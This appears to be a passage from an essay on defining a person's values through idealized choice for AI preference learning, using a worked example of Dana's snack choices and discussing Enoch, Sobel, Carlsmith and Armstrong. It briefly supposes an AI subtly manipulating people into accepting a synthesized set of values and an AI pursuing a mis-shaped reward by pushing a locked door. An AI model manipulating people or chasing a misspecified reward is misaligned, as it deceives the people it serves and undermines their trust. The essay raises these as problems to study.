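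The reply also leaves two things open. The first is the state ideal Dana is in when she chooses. The definition of the metre specified that the metal bar be at the temperature of melting ice, because the bar grows when it warms up. "Value is what the ideal chooser picks" doesn't specify comparable conditions, such as whether ideal Dana is hungry. The second is what ideal Dana prefers beyond her first choice, which an AI system acting for Dana usually needs to know.

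### From a first choice to a full ranking

If ideal Dana always picks decaf over tea and coffee, her choices don't show which of the other two she would want when the decaf runs out. The film-goer who always picks thrillers posed the same problem. Ordinary people sometimes choose their less favoured options, which gives some sign of how they rank them. A flawless chooser never does, so we lose some of the evidence about what Dana wants when we remove her errors.

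We could imagine offering ideal Dana only tea and coffee. If she takes tea, we know how she ranks the drinks, but not how much better each is than the next. We could measure that by offering her gambles. We can set coffee's value at 0 and decaf's at 1. If she is indifferent between tea for certain and a 70 per cent chance of decaf (with coffee otherwise), expected utility theory puts tea at 0.7.

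Suppose she now has only a 50 per cent chance of tea, again with coffee otherwise. By the independence axiom, she should be indifferent between this and a 35 per cent chance of decaf. But if certainty has a special appeal for her, as it does for many people facing Allais's gambles, she might be indifferent at 30 per cent. Then $0.5\,u(\text{tea}) = 0.3$, and tea is worth 0.6 rather than 0.7. We can't say which figure is right unless we require ideal Dana to obey the axiom, or decide that one of the two gambles is the proper way to measure her utility.

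Assuming that the chooser plans well over time leaves another gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a known result about experts whose behaviour we assume to be optimal in a standard model. Their behaviour determines their reward function only up to a *potential*, an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each situation $s$. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$, then

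$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

fits the behaviour equally well, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the expert discounts the future.

Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 inside Dana's usual cafe and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring discounting, she gets 10 extra points for pushing the door open and loses 10 when she leaves. These cancel out on every visit, so her choices don't change. But if somebody locks the door, an AI that still gives 10 points for each push has a reason to keep pushing it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* suggests looking for "robust" reward functions, which would still lead to desired behaviour in a different environment.

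The more we want to learn from the definition, the more rational it requires ideal Dana to be, though it doesn't require this of the actual Dana. To know which drink Dana values most at four o'clock, we need to assume little more than that she values what ideal Dana would pick. To get one ranking that covers hungry and calm days, we need ideal Dana to be consistent across them. To know how much better one drink is than another, we also need ideal Dana to obey something like the independence axiom, which many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants declined to follow even after endorsing it.

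### Why a subjectivist should idealize at all

Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for that person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked why they then appeal to desires the person doesn't have. His analogy is checking the time. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, improving Dana before asking what she wants seems to make sense only if there is already a right answer for her to find.

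One answer is that idealized desires match our judgements about what is good for people better than actual desires do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because many theories could be built to fit those judgements. This leaves subjectivists with a natural reason to trust actual desires, which often give implausible results, but no reason of their own to trust idealized ones. He allows an exception for someone who openly proposes to revise what we mean by "good".

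Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Accurate information directs her desire at the real marriage, so a subjectivist can require it without first assuming that the marriage is good or bad for her. Sobel also doubts that philosophers introduced idealization to rig the results, since someone trying to do that would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover.

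Enoch also argues that a subjectivist who wants a person's good to engage that person should stick to the person's actual desires. Sobel replies that visitors happily ask local people which restaurants are good, and that nobody avoids asking for fear of acquiring alien desires. Enoch wasn't persuaded, as the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows.

Sobel seems right about information, but his argument doesn't justify most of the other improvements in the table. It explains why Lonnie's adviser should know about dehydration, but not why a chooser should have perfect self-control, stop discounting the future or think for a thousand years, since hungry Dana may already understand exactly what the cake is like. The information requirement itself could also take several forms. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the chooser have no false beliefs, while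 David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Someone who has never thought about opera meets Williams's condition on that subject but could fail Lewis's badly.

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders have both missed how different the roles of idealization can be. One role is to show Dana what the cake is like, and another is to settle a conflict between her health and her pleasure. Full-information accounts tend to treat settling the conflict as if it only required showing her more of what her options are like.

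Refusing to idealize doesn't avoid the problem. Donald Hubin proposed counting only the things people already want for their own sake, together with the facts about how to get them. Sobel quotes Enoch, who asks in response why those desires should count and the others shouldn't. The same question applies to someone who counts every desire equally, because Dana's desires conflict and the system can order only one thing from the trolley.

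### Many ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people have many possible ideal selves and that nothing singles out one of them as the true standard. He starts with a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a slot in its program. We could make this robot far more intelligent and check that the slot hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to idealize the robot to learn its goal, because we could read the slot.

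People have no such slot, as far as anyone knows. An idealization is supposed to turn their tangled wants into something that can play the same role, so we can't test it by checking whether it preserved the slot's contents. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns about a novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false claims or errors in logic. If he reads it, he will think it helped him see clearly, and if he doesn't, he will go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. Being fully informed seems to require reading the novel, but that's a poor reason to call the egoist his real self.

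One could try to exclude influences that would work whatever their content, since a speaker who could talk anyone into anything is a suspicious source of values. But this test would also exclude the attachment people form to whichever town they grow up in, which few of them regard as a trick. It would not exclude the novel, because a different book would not have had the same effect.

More information wouldn't settle such cases, just as it didn't tell SuperReasoner how to weigh pleasure against health. A larger mind would have the same difficulty. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain as large as a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery that he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. The original would rather have happy puppies, and he can't tell whether his successor has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

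Someone could stipulate the ideal conditions, as the makers of the metre stipulated a temperature. A different temperature would have worked as well for the metre, because physicists can convert a length at one temperature into a length at another. There is no such conversion between what Dana chooses before lunch and what she chooses after it. A stipulation can still be useful when it is public. Readers of the soda-tax research know that the benchmark is a dietitian with perfect self-control, and those who object to the benchmark can discount the result. But the research shows only what people would drink under those conditions, which doesn't settle whether that is what they *value*.

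A second option is to look for answers on which the different methods agree. Carlsmith expects some agreement. For example, hardly any plausible ideal version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that eating bricks would be a mistake. This is an improvement on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, under which a love of bricks is as good a candidate as any other value.

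Armstrong's comparison with a town that has only two kinds of weather shows the limits of this approach. Every day is either sunny or has a snowstorm, so air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all lead to the same forecast. When it rains one day, they no longer do. Similarly, what people choose, what they say and what they regret correlate well in everyday life, partly because people who regret something tend to complain about it and avoid it next time. The correlation could break down in the unfamiliar situations that a powerful AI might create.

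The seven definitions tend to give the same answer in cases where people would have agreed without them. All seven could imply that Fred wants the box with the diamond, because he has one false belief about how to get what he wants. They differ even over a choice of snack. When Dana is hungry and takes cake from the trolley instead of fruit, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't rank the two. A fitted model implies that she prefers fruit if the modeller lists hunger as a source of error, and cake if not. An assistant following OpenAI's rule would mention the fruit and let her choose.

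Some people nevertheless act on the assumption that all good ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. They reason that if this is true, anyone who refuses to follow them loses something, and if it is false, there was no right answer to lose. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this works only for people who don't yet know what they care about, because someone with firm convictions could give up a cause worth fighting for and end up with an arbitrary result.

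### Letting the person set the standard

The remaining option is to use the person's own standards, as coherent extrapolated volition does in part. Armstrong worked out a more detailed version in a research agenda on synthesizing human preferences. It starts from *partial preferences*, comparisons that people make in their heads while holding most things constant, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". An AI would identify these in a person's mental models, including those that appear when the person is asked a short hypothetical question. The agenda excludes long questions because they could create the preference they were meant to find.

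Each partial preference has a weight. The AI extends these preferences to new situations, adds them up, and adjusts their weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's preferences. Suppose Dana is hungry. Her wish for cake has a weight of 5, and her wish to be healthy, which favours fruit, has a weight of 4. She would also prefer not to let hunger make her decisions. If that meta-preference is strong enough to reduce the cake's weight by 30 per cent, it falls to 3.5 and she gets fruit. If the reduction is only 10 per cent, the cake's weight is 4.5 and she gets cake. Meta-preferences therefore have influence but don't automatically win, which seems to fit most people better than a rule under which the higher-level wish always prevails.

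This avoids the impossibility theorem by using mental models as well as behaviour. Armstrong states that treating those models as preferences is a normative assumption that people choose to make and that nothing in the universe requires. The method filters out wishes that depend on false beliefs, but it isn't meant to improve anyone's character, so a selfish person's synthesized values will be selfish.

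*Toy model #6* gives rationality an unusually small role. Armstrong treats it as just one way to resolve contradictions between preferences, to be used as far as the person's own meta-preferences support it. People don't always change their minds when they can't find the flaw in an argument, and he thinks we shouldn't want them to, especially if they aren't very good at finding flaws. Dana would therefore get a more consistent set of values if she trusted arguments than if she trusted her gut. This approach assumes much less about how people ought to think than the economists' model of a perfect reasoner does.

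A reader of the agenda noted that once we have specified the procedure and the model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" against which an AI could check its answer. This is the same defence as the one for the metre bar. It is awkward here because many people would reject *any* list of values that a machine said were theirs. Armstrong recognizes this and suggests involving the person in the construction. He also raises the possibility that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting a synthesis that seemed safe. Another reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI even less. Manipulating Dana into agreement would also give up the main attraction of the approach, that her own standards decide.

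### Where the standards stop

Dana's standards for idealizing herself can conflict, just as her choices of snacks do. On Monday morning she wants her rested, sensible self to decide, but on Friday night she finds that self too dull to defer to. We can't settle the conflict by asking which standard an idealized Dana would prefer, because we would already need a standard to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to settle the matter by a vote, using the best procedure.

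Requiring the ideal Dana to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help much, because it excludes far too little. The altruist is glad of his choice afterward whether he reads the novel or leaves it on the shelf, so both versions of him pass. Many victims of thorough brainwashing would pass too.

The definition sets no limit on how much checking to add. If ten copies of Dana review each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, a hundred copies could review the reviewers for a million. Each addition might catch a mistake that the previous reviewers missed. An actual investigation can stop when further checking is no longer worth the effort, but judging that requires some of the values we were trying to define.

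Armstrong stops the regress by putting meta-preferences in order. Each one may refer only to those below it, and the AI combines those at the top by a standard method even if they conflict with that method. He acknowledges that the construction rests on a few arbitrary choices and hopes that other reasonable choices would also avoid disaster. A commenter on *A theory of human values* accepts that control must at some point pass to a framework or reflection procedure that somebody specified in advance. The commenter isn't sure that Armstrong's version is far from that point, but doubts whether people's basic preferences should be forced into a single utility function if nothing about those people calls for it.

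Carlsmith concludes instead that people can treat their possible selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. A friend of his was distressed to think that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. This seems a sensible way to live, but it abandons the definition of values by idealized choice, because if Dana can overrule ideal Dana without making a mistake, ideal Dana's choice doesn't determine what Dana values.

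The regress is most damaging to anyone who hoped to define values without making any judgement about what matters. Every definition stops somewhere, including the metre's, so idealization is better judged by what it excludes. Dana's behaviour fit four accounts of her snack choices. Idealization rules out the contrarian, because no plausible amount of information or reflection would make her take the opposite food in both states. The fruit lover, the cake lover and the changer remain, and choosing among them requires a view about whether hunger distorts what she wants, reveals it or changes it. The remaining ambiguity is in the choice of conditions, and it's much harder to argue about an unlimited supply of planners than about the effects of hunger.

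### Favouring planners that work for many goals

A commenter on Armstrong's summary of his work on reward learning suggested a prior over the planners themselves. The commenter would score each planner by the average reward it earns on randomly chosen reward functions, with simpler functions more likely, and treat planners with higher scores as more probable. If reward functions and their opposites are equally likely, reversing a planner turns a good score into an equally bad one. This prior therefore distinguishes a planner-reward pair from its reverse, which the preference for simplicity couldn't reliably do.

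In Dana's case, let a planner's score $S$ be the share of situations in which it picks what she wants. The changer's planner scores 1, the fruit lover's and cake lover's planners each score ½, and the contrarian's scores 0. One way to turn scores into probabilities is

$$P(p) \propto e^{\lambda S(p)},$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly we expect people to be competent. If all four reward functions start out equally likely, her choices lead to these probabilities:

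| $\lambda$ | Changer | Fruit lover | Cake lover | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Rationality becomes a matter of degree. At $\lambda = 0$, we assume nothing about Dana's competence and learn nothing about her values. A moderate $\lambda$ makes the contrarian unlikely while leaving room for ordinary mistakes. As $\lambda$ grows, we come closer to assuming that Dana never makes mistakes, so every cake counts as something she wanted. This differs from the idealized-choice definition because $\lambda$ describes the competence of the actual Dana.

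The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, arguing that planners that work for many goals are more likely to exist. Natural selection can't fully support this prior, because it acts on what animals do. A reversed pair behaves exactly like the original, so both would leave the same number of descendants. A better argument is that people constantly take on new goals, such as winning an unfamiliar game, and pursue them with much the same abilities. A reversed planner would need every new goal to be reversed too, which is far-fetched, though no behaviour rules it out.

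The prior also handles ordinary bias poorly. A planner that ignores Dana's goals and always takes cake when hungry and fruit when calm scores ½ on average, the same as one that serves her goals whenever she is calm. The prior gives the fruit lover and the cake lover the same probability at every value of $\lambda$. Assuming her wants are constant removes the changer and the contrarian but leaves the fruit lover and the cake lover tied at 50 per cent each.

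We could break the tie by counting how often each situation occurs. If Dana is hungry on one trolley visit in four, a planner that errs only when she is hungry scores ¾, and one that errs only when she is calm scores ¼. With $\lambda = 2$ and constant wants, the probability that she is a fruit lover is then 73 per cent. But if her office moves lunch later, so that she is hungry on three visits in four, the same calculation gives a 73 per cent probability that she is a cake lover, although she still takes cake when hungry and fruit when calm.
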